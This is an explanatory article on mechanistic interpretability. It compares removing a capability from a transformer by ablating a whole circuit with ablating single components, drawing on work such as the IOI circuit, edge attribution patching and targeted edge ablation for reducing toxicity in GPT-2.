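# Removing a capability from a transformer by ablating its circuit, compared with ablating single components

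## What a circuit is and what removing it means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how the network's inner workings produce these scores. They often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, which is a small set of the network's parts, and the connections between them, that causes the behaviour. If the explanation is right, switching off the circuit should stop the behaviour. Researchers do this to test their explanations, and some hope to remove unwanted abilities from models the same way.

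A simpler experiment switches off one component and leaves the rest of the model running. The result can be misleading, because a component may look unimportant when another does the same job, or look specific to one ability when many depend on it. Comparing circuit removal with single-component removal means measuring how completely each removes the target ability and what else the model loses.

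### The transformer as a graph

At every token position, the network carries a vector, a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The heads work in parallel, each taking information from the stream at some token positions and adding it to the stream at another. The MLP block works on each position separately, passing the vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks add their output to the stream rather than overwriting it, so that output stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it.

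Because writing is addition, the stream unrolls into a sum. In the notation of Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, with R(l) for the stream after layer l, A(l, j) for the output of head j in that layer and M(l) for the output of its MLP block:

R(l) = R(l − 1) + A(l, 1) + A(l, 2) + … + M(l)

R(0) is the embedding, the vector that represents the input token. Here, a component is an attention head or an MLP block. The input to each component is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Treating each term in this sum as a separate connection gives a graph whose nodes are the input, the output and the components. An edge connects one component's output to the input of a later component.

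*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) counts the nodes and edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as their standard example. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Its 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, input and output make 158 nodes. An edge connects every pair of nodes except heads in the same layer, which run in parallel and cannot feed each other, so there are 11,611 edges. Newer models have more components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B. The graph becomes huge only when single neurons serve as the nodes, since the models in that paper have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

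Ablating a component means replacing its activity, while the model runs, with a value that carries no information about the input, such as zero or an average over many inputs. The choice of value affects the result, sometimes substantially. Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. Li and colleagues cut the edge from one head to a later head by replacing the first head's term in the sum that the later head takes as input. Single-component ablation removes one component, while circuit ablation removes all the components or edges of a circuit at once.

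### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

A circuit is usually defined as a sparse part of the model's computational graph that is responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can test whether it is responsible in two ways. They can keep the circuit and ablate everything outside it, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient, or "faithful" in older usage. Only the second test removes the circuit. The researcher ablates it and keeps the rest of the model, and the circuit is necessary if the behaviour then fails. Sufficiency and necessity are both matters of degree.

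Much of the published support for circuits comes from the first test. For example, Yao and colleagues built circuits for factual, linguistic and commonsense knowledge in GPT-2 medium, then ran the circuits alone. With less than a tenth of the graph, the model kept over 70% of its original performance, measured by how often the right answer was among its ten top-ranked tokens. On a few kinds of fact, the circuit alone did better than the whole model. When the task was to name a landmark's country, the score on held-out examples rose from 0.16 to 0.36. These results are good evidence that the circuit can do the task, but they don't show what the rest of the graph could do without it.

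A toy example shows why the two tests can give different results. Suppose a model's output depends on two components, a and b, each worth 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Whether the results differ depends on how the model combines a and b.

| Output | Intact value | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
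| a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the output is the sum of a and b, single ablations give a fair picture, and the loss from removing both components is the sum of the individual losses. If it is the maximum, either component can make up for the loss of the other. Someone who ablates a, restores it and then ablates b will see no change either time and conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the output. If it is the product, removing either component destroys the output, and removing the other as well has no further effect, except perhaps more damage elsewhere. By the two tests, a alone is sufficient but not necessary when the output is the maximum, and necessary but not sufficient when it is the product.

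Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three arrangements ADDER, OR and AND gates and work out which of their edges a circuit needs to pass each test. The smallest set of edges that preserves the behaviour contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit therefore tends to leave out the spare routes that must also be cut to remove the behaviour. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast, describing a sufficient set as a path through the graph from input to output and a necessary set as a cut across the graph. Real components do not behave as clean logic gates, so the rule about smallest sets is an idealisation, but the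 underlying difference between sufficient and necessary sets seems solid.

In trained models, a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour can be much larger than the set of edges whose removal disrupts it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and lifeless things, found that the sufficient circuits were often large and spread out. Yet ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges pushed the measure of preserved behaviour below 0.1 in all four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B. Restoring a circuit's activity can also have a different effect from deleting it. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish activity that is sufficient to restore a behaviour when copied into a run on an altered prompt from activity that is necessary to maintain the behaviour in a normal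 run. They warn that neither implies the other. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared the effects of restoring and deleting the same circuits in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a substantial difference in all five cases.

The literature uses "completeness" in different senses. Yao and colleagues use it to mean that a circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself (sufficiency), while Chen and colleagues use it to mean that the behaviour fails once the circuit is removed (necessity). The original meaning, discussed below, differs from both.

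### The interaction between two removals

The last column of the table comes from a short formula. Write loss(A) for the drop in the output when A alone is ablated, and loss(A, B) for the drop when both are:

interaction(A, B) = loss(A, B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

The interaction between components A and B is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Equivalently, it is how much the loss from removing B changes when A has already been removed. The interaction is positive if each component matters more without the other, as when one can substitute for the other, and negative if each matters less. Negative interactions occur, for example, when a task needs both components, so removing the second changes little once the first is gone. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) interpret the sign this way in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

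The effect of ablating several components together often differs from the sum of their individual ablation effects, even though components add their outputs to the residual stream. This is because later layers apply nonlinear operations to the total, so the effect of one contribution depends on what else is in the stream. One ablated component may also feed another, in which case the two removals partly break the same path and their losses overlap.

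For more than two components the formula extends to every subset. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction of a set T by adding up the ablation effects of all its subsets with alternating signs:

interaction(T) = sum over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × loss(S)

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and the loss for the empty set is zero. The joint effect of ablating a set is then exactly the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, where the interaction of a one-component subset is the effect of ablating that component alone. Measuring only single components and pairs can miss an effect. For example, if the output is the maximum of three equal components, removing any one or two causes no loss, but removing all three does. A set of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, too many to measure in practice, so finding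 out what removing a circuit does generally requires removing it.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-studied circuit in any language model has 26 attention heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found it in GPT-2 small and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit's task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit margin, the model's score for the right token minus its score for the main wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). GPT-2 small has an average margin of 3.56 and scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

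The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred, and where. Induction heads produce the same signal less directly, using information about the first "John" that previous-token heads have copied to the position after it. These three classes contain nine heads in total. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".

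The three name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to into the output. Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by computing what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two negative name-mover heads also attend to a name, but they lower its score. This reduces the margin, so ablating one of them can make the model appear better at the task. Wang and colleagues guess that such heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training.

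Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name-mover heads by accident. They ablated all three name-movers at once to check that they had missed no copies, and the model still solved the task nearly as well as before because other heads had taken over the output. Together, the name-movers and backups look much like max(a, b), where one large input is enough. A backup component matters little in the intact model but much more once another component has been ablated. Self-repair is the broader term for any change in later components that makes up for part of what an ablation removed.

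The eight heads labelled as backups are a mixed group, though. Only four closely resemble name-movers, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that three of those four contribute about as much with the name-movers present as without them, so they act more as parallel contributors than as true backups. Some of the other heads do become more important after the name-movers are removed. In the same measurements, every pairing of an S-inhibition head with one of the nine heads that supply its signal has a negative interaction, which is a clear case of the chain-like arrangement.

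With all heads outside the circuit ablated, the margin is still 87% of the full model's, so the circuit passes the sufficiency test fairly well. A circuit without any backup heads also passes that test, so Wang and colleagues added a criterion called completeness, which requires that ablating any subset of the circuit's heads lower performance by a similar amount in the circuit alone and in the full model. The two stayed close when random subsets or whole classes of heads were ablated, but a search for the worst subsets found some that left them as much as 3.09 apart, which is most of the original margin. Even this circuit therefore leaves out some of what the model can use when heads are ablated. The circuit also consists only of attention heads. All of these experiments left the MLP blocks in place, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

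### A failed behaviour and a missing capability

When an ablation reduces the IOI margin to zero, the model stops giving the right answer on a particular kind of sentence, but it may still be able to tell who received the drink. Li and colleagues aim to break behaviours "as opposed to erasing information". They define a behaviour as a distribution of inputs with their correct labels on which the model's loss, its average prediction error, stays below some threshold. Removing the behaviour means pushing the loss above that threshold without raising it on any behaviour that shares no inputs with the target. In practice, one tests this with a forget set of examples covering what the model should lose and a retain set covering what it should keep. Specificity is the degree to which a removal harms its target more than other tasks.

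A capability covers more prompts than any one experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that experiments of this kind don't show how a model behaves on prompts outside the set the researcher used, and small changes of wording can matter. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), the intact model's rate of preferring the wrong name rose from under 1% to 23%. The heads they had found rely on detecting the duplicated name, and here both names are duplicated. The model still names Mary in most of these sentences, so it may be using some mechanism besides the procedure above. Testing an ablation only on the original templates would not show whether that mechanism survives.

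Removing almost any large enough group of components makes a model worse at everything, so a drop in accuracy after circuit ablation means little by itself. Li and Subramani therefore compare each circuit with a matched control, a random set of components of the same size with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They count only the drop in accuracy beyond the control's as evidence that the circuit is necessary for the task.

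An ablation acts while the model runs and leaves the trained weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off gets the old model back. Even if someone writes the removal into the weights, the remaining components may hold most of what the model needs to relearn the behaviour. A relearning test checks for this by briefly retraining the model after the removal. If the behaviour returns after far fewer examples than a model that never had it would need, much of the capability was still there.

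## Choosing which connections or components to remove

Most methods for choosing what to ablate look for a sufficient circuit, meaning a set of components or edges that can produce the behaviour on its own. Researchers then ablate that circuit to remove the behaviour. The alternative is to search directly for a cut, a small set of edges whose removal disables the behaviour. Searches for sufficient circuits are much better tested, but researchers designed them to explain behaviours, and the edges that explain a behaviour are not always the best ones to remove.

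### Activation patching

Most of these searches build on activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of every MLP block. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces one block's output with the saved version, and measures how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for each block shows which ones carry information about the landmark.

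The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is similar but calls for a different answer. Noising copies activity from the corrupted run into the clean run to show which activity the behaviour depends on. Denoising does the reverse and shows which activity is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising is a form of ablation because the copied activity lacks the clean prompt's information about whatever differs between the prompts.

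Patching only detects components whose activity differs between the two runs, so the choice of prompts limits what it can find. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses any that register that the answer should be a country, because their activity is the same in both runs. In the indirect object task, changing one name so that no name occurs twice picks out the components that detect repetition, while changing all the names picks out every component involved. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompt pairs that differ narrowly for exploring a model and a wide range of prompts for confirming a circuit. If a circuit is identified using only narrow differences, it may omit components that support the capability, and part of the capability may survive ablation.

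Path patching changes only what one chosen later component receives, so it can test a single edge. Testing every edge this way takes a separate run of the model per edge for each example. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges by the count given earlier, or 32,491 when each head's query, key and value inputs have separate edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. ACDC, an automated search from 2023, patches edges one after another and discards those with little effect, but it also becomes slow as models grow.

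### Estimating the effect of every edge with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching every edge without patching any of them. It relies on gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes when some activity changes slightly. Take an edge from component u to component v. Write z(u) for the output of u on the clean prompt, z′(u) for its output on the corrupted prompt, and L for a loss that rises as the model gets worse at the task, such as the logit margin with its sign reversed. The score of the edge is

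score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. The score is the change that patching would make, multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to that change. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score every edge in the model.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC and was much faster. This surprised them, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does in full. They suggest narrowing down the edges with EAP, then running ACDC on the rest.

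EAP can give an edge the wrong score because it uses a gradient, which describes the effect of a tiny change, while patching makes a large one. Suppose an edge carries the value 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the model's margin equals this value up to a ceiling of 1. Patching the edge lowers the margin from 1 to 0, so the true increase in loss is 1. But a small change around 3 leaves the margin at 1, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

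Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, a technique for attributing a network's output to its input. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If x and x′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of blends,

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂(input of v)

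In the example, suppose m is 5 and the edge's value changes in proportion to the blend. The gradient is then taken at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first value is below the ceiling, so the average gradient is a fifth of its full size and the score is 0.6. This still underestimates the true effect, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

The whole procedure for finding a circuit with EAP-IG goes as follows:

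1. Write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts whose tokens line up, and choose a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit margin.
2. Run the model on both prompts of each pair and save every component's output.
3. Run it on the blended embeddings, compute the gradients and score every edge. Hanna and colleagues use five blends.
4. Choose a number of edges, and select that many by a greedy search on the absolute size of their scores.
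5. Drop any component left without an incoming or outgoing edge.
6. Run the model on the clean prompts with every edge outside the circuit corrupted, and measure how much of the behaviour survives.
7. Repeat with more edges until enough of it does.

The score in step 6 is usually (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where "circuit" is the measure with only the circuit intact, and "clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's results on clean and corrupted prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used binary search to find the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance.

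Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and full activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's clearest gain was on subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were left empty after step 5 because so many selected heads had no input. EAP-IG avoided this by scoring highly the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. On indirect object identification, however, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when measured by logit margin, while circuits from full patching soon passed 0.8.

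EAP-IG's top-ranked edges, down to about the fiftieth, overlap more with those from full patching than EAP's do, although its scores are not consistently closer to the true patching effects. The top of the ranking is what matters for someone who plans to ablate only a few dozen edges.

### What these methods need, and how researchers rank them

EAP and EAP-IG both need an aligned corrupted prompt for every clean one, which in practice restricts the behaviours they can study, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* used pairs such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the", which call for a living and a lifeless noun respectively. A plausibility check left 16,305 pairs. Requiring the key words to be single tokens in all four models cut this to 9,532, and each model got only 45–50% of those right. The search used the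 pairs that the model got right, so the circuits describe how each model handles one sentence pattern when it succeeds. Some behaviours have no natural corrupted counterpart. For instance, it is hard to say what the aligned counterpart of an abusive forum comment would be.

Researchers sometimes use average activity instead of a corrupted prompt, but the results tend to be worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model in Llama 3.1 models. EAP's average distance was 0.08 with corrupted prompts and 0.15 with average activity.

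The measure comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. *MIB* tested methods on four tasks and found that attribution methods like EAP-IG and methods that learn a mask over the edges did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams competing on the same benchmark improved on these results by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effect was unstable. Attribution methods can also identify different edges as important, so the choice of method can affect how much a removal damages other capabilities.

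These rankings come from keeping a circuit and patching the rest of the model, not from removing the circuit. Mueller and colleagues test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and compute two scores. One is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the other is higher for circuits that behave like the full model, including the parts of it that lower performance. Step 4 above ranks edges by absolute score, so it also selects edges that work against the behaviour, like those from the negative name-mover heads in the indirect object circuit. Including these edges makes the circuit represent the model more accurately, but ablating them tends to strengthen the behaviour. Someone choosing edges to remove would probably do better to keep the sign of the score and take only those that help the model do the task.

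### Why a sufficient circuit need not be a small cut

A search for a sufficient circuit keeps all the edges that the behaviour needs, but disabling the behaviour may require removing far fewer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The circuit has three edges, from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron and from "Peace" to the neuron. The behaviour needs all three, so corrupting any one of them breaks it.

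The gap can be much larger in trained models. In the animacy study, restoring 85% of the behaviour took a circuit with 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other three models, but ablating the 20 top-ranked edges was enough to disrupt the behaviour in all four. Ablating the whole sufficient circuit would also disrupt it, but removing a tenth of a model's edges would probably disrupt many other behaviours too. Passing tests of both sufficiency and necessity means little unless the circuit is also small, because the full model passes both for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out.

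Redundancy causes the opposite problem, since a model may have several routes to the same answer and a sufficient circuit needs only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that any cut must contain at least one edge from every sufficient circuit, because a circuit it missed could still produce the behaviour. The smallest cut is therefore a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that contains at least one edge from every sufficient circuit. Conversely, the smallest sufficient circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one edge from every cut. A search that returns one sufficient circuit therefore finds only one of the many sets that a cut must hit.

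The proof assumes that adding parts to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Language models probably violate this, since adding a negative head to a circuit can lower its performance. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network whose correct output is an input bit x₂. Three of its parts compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the network combines them by exclusive or, so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part gives wrong answers, so all three look essential, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the right answer. Testing one removal at a time can therefore overstate what a circuit needs, and ablating more parts can do less harm than ablating fewer. The paper's experiments cover only small image classifiers, and finding a minimum hitting set is computationally hard in general. For language models, the theorem therefore mainly helps explain why the usual searches fall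 short.

Most circuit searches use noising, which misses the interchangeable edges of an OR gate when it corrupts them one at a time. Denoising finds these edges, because restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but it misses the edges of an AND gate. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC, EAP and a learned mask on GPT-2 small, both with noising alone and with noising and denoising combined. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing an end year later than a start year, and grammatical agreement.

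At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuits hurt task performance more than removing the ordinary ones. The gap was largest for EAP, whose noising form completely misses interchangeable edges and backup heads. But when Chen and colleagues ran the standard test, keeping each circuit and ablating the rest, the combined and ordinary circuits preserved the behaviour about equally well. The standard test can therefore fail to show that one circuit is clearly better for removal. Even the combined search does not minimise the number of edges that must be removed to disable the capability.

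### Learning a cut directly

In a 2023 workshop paper, Li and colleagues gave an early description of the more direct approach, which they call targeted edge ablation. They used it to make GPT-2 small generate less toxic text. The method needs examples of the unwanted behaviour and a sample of ordinary text, but no matched pairs of prompts.

They begin by writing the model as the graph of 158 nodes and 11,611 edges described earlier. Ideally, they would then try every set of edges and keep the best, but there are far too many sets. Gradient descent cannot search them directly either, since an edge is either ablated or not. They therefore relax the choice and give each edge a weight w between 0 and 1. For an edge from A to B, component B receives

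w × v(A) + (1 − w) × μ(A)

where v(A) is A's normal output and μ(A) is the value that replaces it under ablation. A weight of 1 leaves the edge intact, 0 ablates it, and anything in between mixes the two. All the weights together form a mask. It starts with every weight at 1, so the model initially behaves as usual, and training changes only the mask. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

The training loss has three terms:

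loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ(t) × R

The first term is meant to preserve the model's general ability. The second term is subtracted, so training favours making the model worse at predicting toxic text, and α sets the weight of this term. R penalizes the number of ablated edges. Its weight λ(t) grows during training, and Li and colleagues found that this tends to make the mask remove the behaviour first and then reduce the number of ablations. For GPT-2 they set λ(t) to (t − 20)/10,000, so R penalizes ablations only after t = 20.

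The paper seems to define R incorrectly for GPT-2. It gives R as the sum of all the weights w, which counts the edges that remain, so penalising R would encourage more ablation. A footnote and the appendix both make clear that R should penalise large sets of ablated edges.

After training, Li and colleagues round the mask by ablating every edge whose weight is at or below a threshold and fully restoring the others. They don't give the threshold for GPT-2. The chosen edges stay ablated whenever the model runs.

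The ordinary text was 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The toxic text came from comments on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board that Google's Perspective tool had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. Li and colleagues trained one mask with zero as the replacement value and α = 0.2, which ablated 12 edges, or about 0.1% of the total. A second mask, with average activity as the replacement value and α = 0.15, ablated 84 edges. Because the masks differ in replacement value, α and number of edges, the difference in their results can't be attributed to the number of edges alone.

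### What the 12 and 84 cuts did to GPT-2

Li and colleagues compared the masks with three ways of retraining the model. Gradient ascent trains it to predict toxic text badly. Joint fine-tuning also trains it to predict ordinary text well, using the first two terms of the loss above. Task arithmetic trains the model to produce more toxic text, then subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original model's parameters.

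The "well-predicted" row covers toxic sequences on which the original model had a loss below 5. The "worst prompts" are those the original model continued with text that Detoxify, a separate classifier, scored above 0.9 for toxicity.

| Measure | Original | 12 edges ablated | 84 edges ablated | Joint fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity on worst prompts | 0.944 | 0.567 | 0.441 | 0.008 | 0.631 | 0.013 |
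| Mean toxicity of output | 0.453 | 0.328 | 0.280 | 0.009 | 0.351 | 0.015 |
| Loss on toxic text | 4.954 | 5.027 | 4.895 | 11.817 | 5.357 | 21.339 |
| Loss on well-predicted toxic text | 4.435 | 4.486 | 4.470 | 13.020 | 4.827 | 20.980 |
| Loss on ordinary text | 4.264 | 4.280 | 4.180 | 4.240 | 4.427 | 15.287 |
| Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage | 4.617 | 4.623 | 4.515 | 7.402 | 4.731 | 18.415 |

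The ablations made the model's output less toxic with almost no harm to its other performance. On the worst prompts, mean toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567 with 12 edges ablated and to 0.441 with 84. Joint fine-tuning reduced it to 0.008, but partly by making the model much worse at predicting text after toxic input. The fine-tuned model's loss on ordinary text following a toxic passage rose from 4.617 to 7.402, while both ablated models had losses close to the original model's or slightly lower.

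The figures for the worst prompts probably overstate the effect. Li and colleagues selected these prompts because the original model had produced very toxic text on them, so a second set of outputs from the same model might also have scored lower on average. The mean over all toxic prompts, which doesn't have this problem, fell by 28% with 12 edges ablated and by 38% with 84.

The removal failed by the paper's own definition, which requires the loss on the behaviour to rise above a threshold. The loss on toxic text barely changed, from 4.954 before ablation to 5.027 with 12 edges ablated and 4.895 with 84. Li and colleagues don't specify the threshold for GPT-2, but they treat a loss below 5 as low when selecting the well-predicted sequences. On those sequences, the average loss was still under 4.5 after either ablation. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the increase from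 4.435 to 4.486 means the model gave each token of this toxic text about 5% less probability on average. Joint fine-tuning reduced that probability by a factor of more than 5,000.

The table also contradicts the paper's claim that the 12-edge ablation beats task arithmetic on every measure. Task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more, to 5.357, and Li and colleagues chose that loss as one measure of how well a removal works. The ablation did lead to less toxic output and less harm to performance on ordinary text.

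It is unclear why the output improved so much when the loss barely changed. Most tokens in a toxic comment are ordinary words, so making a few offensive words less likely could alter what the model writes without moving the average much. The masks may also have worked partly by steering the model towards ordinary web prose, rather than only by cutting a toxicity circuit. Ablating 84 edges lowered the loss on ordinary text by 0.084, but it also lowered the loss on toxic text, which was meant to rise, by 0.059. On this held-out text, the mask therefore improved the training objective only by making the model better at predicting web pages. The 12-edge mask roughly broke even, raising the loss on ordinary text by 0.016 for a weighted gain of 0.015 on toxic text. In any case, an ablated model that predicts toxic comments about as well as before has kept most of what it learned about them.

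The experiment also can't show whether ablating a coordinated set of edges is better than ablating one component. The paper, including its appendices, reports no results for a model with a single attention head or MLP block ablated, or with 12 random edges ablated. Li and colleagues acknowledge that better baselines would strengthen their results. They also say that splitting heads into query, key and value parts could make the ablations more precise, and that random samples of activity may be better replacement values than zeros or averages.

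### A digit classifier, and what followed

In an appendix, Li and colleagues applied the method to a much smaller network, where it worked by the paper's definition. They trained an image classifier with 50 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to remove its ability to recognise one of them, such as 3, using 30 examples. The mask could have done this by disconnecting the output for 3. To prevent that, they grouped the ten digits into five pairs with one output each, so the network still needed 3's output to recognise the digit paired with it.

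In this experiment each edge was a single weight of the network, and the penalty R was the sum of √(1 − w) over all edges. The square root favours ablating an edge fully or not at all, because half-ablating two edges adds about 1.41 to the penalty, while fully ablating one and keeping the other adds 1. After rounding at a threshold of 0.5, the mask ablated 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new images of 3 fell from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%, and accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. The method can therefore find a selective cut when the graph is fine enough and the behaviour is simple. GPT-2's heads and MLP blocks are far coarser than single weights, and toxicity is much less well defined than one digit.

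Li and colleagues argue that a mask has an advantage over fine-tuning because it can change so little. Fine-tuning can adjust all of GPT-2 small's parameters, more than 100 million, and the model may just memorise a small set of bad examples. A mask can only disconnect parts that already exist, so it depends on whatever specialisation the model has learned. The results fit this argument, but they also show a drawback of making such limited changes. The ablated models kept their general ability, but they also kept most of their ability to predict toxic text.

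Yao and colleagues later defined edge ablation in nearly the same words and notation as the paper. Learned masks over edges also became common, although later researchers mostly used them to preserve a behaviour. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) took the idea from research on making models smaller and faster. It trains a mask to find a sparse circuit that still does the task, and sets a target for how many edges to remove instead of using a gradually rising penalty. Masking edges separately requires keeping the outputs of all earlier components in memory, which makes training more demanding than it is when masking whole components. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also selects edges for a sufficient circuit, and learns the constant that replaces each ablated component's output. Others have since used edge pruning to choose which weights to retrain for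 unlearning.

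## What to put in place of the removed activity, and which controls to run

After choosing what to ablate, a researcher has to choose a value to replace the removed activity. This choice can change the measured effect several-fold, because a bad replacement value lowers performance more than the missing information alone would. Researchers also need to run controls before treating a drop in performance as evidence that the model used the ablated part for the task.

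### Four kinds of ablation

Here, a(x) is a component's output on prompt x, and D is the set of prompts under study. Kinds of ablation differ in the value they replace a(x) with.

| Ablation | Replacement for a(x) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | the average of a(x′) over prompts x′ in D | What does the model lose if the component gives its usual output whatever the prompt? |
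| Resample (or interchange) | a(x′) for a random prompt x′ from D | What happens if the component's output belongs to a different prompt? |
| Optimal | the best constant, a* | How well could the model do without any information from the component? |

Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If M(x) is the intact model's prediction and M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output set to a, then

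a* = the value of a that minimises the average over D of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The loss gap is the average of L after an ablation, and a larger gap means the ablation changed the model's predictions more.

None of the four replacement values depends on x, but activity patched in from a corrupted prompt does, a method Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. Because the corrupted prompt closely matches x, the copied activity may still contain information that helps with the task.

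*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a way to resample that takes little compute, by shifting the activity along a batch of 25 inputs so that each input receives another's. For mean ablation, Li and Janson average over 20,000 prompts, separately at each token position. Few prompts reach the last positions, so an average taken there could reveal which prompt it came from, and they therefore pool all the late positions into one average.

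### A head whose output is mostly constant

Suppose a model has to complete sentences with a person's name, and its main wrong answer is an ordinary word such as "the". One attention head raises the logit of every name by 2.0 on every prompt. It raises the logit of the right name by a further 0.5, and this part depends on the prompt. The head therefore adds 2.5 to the logit margin between the right name and "the".

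Zero ablation removes all 2.5 that the head adds to the right name. Mean ablation removes only 0.5, because the head's average output still raises every name by 2.0. The extra 0.5 goes to a different name on each prompt, so with many names it averages out to almost nothing for any one of them. Resample ablation also removes 0.5 from the right name, but adds it to the name from some other prompt, which could make that name a strong competitor. Optimal ablation should be close to mean ablation here. Li and Janson note that the mean is the best constant when the model's output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error.

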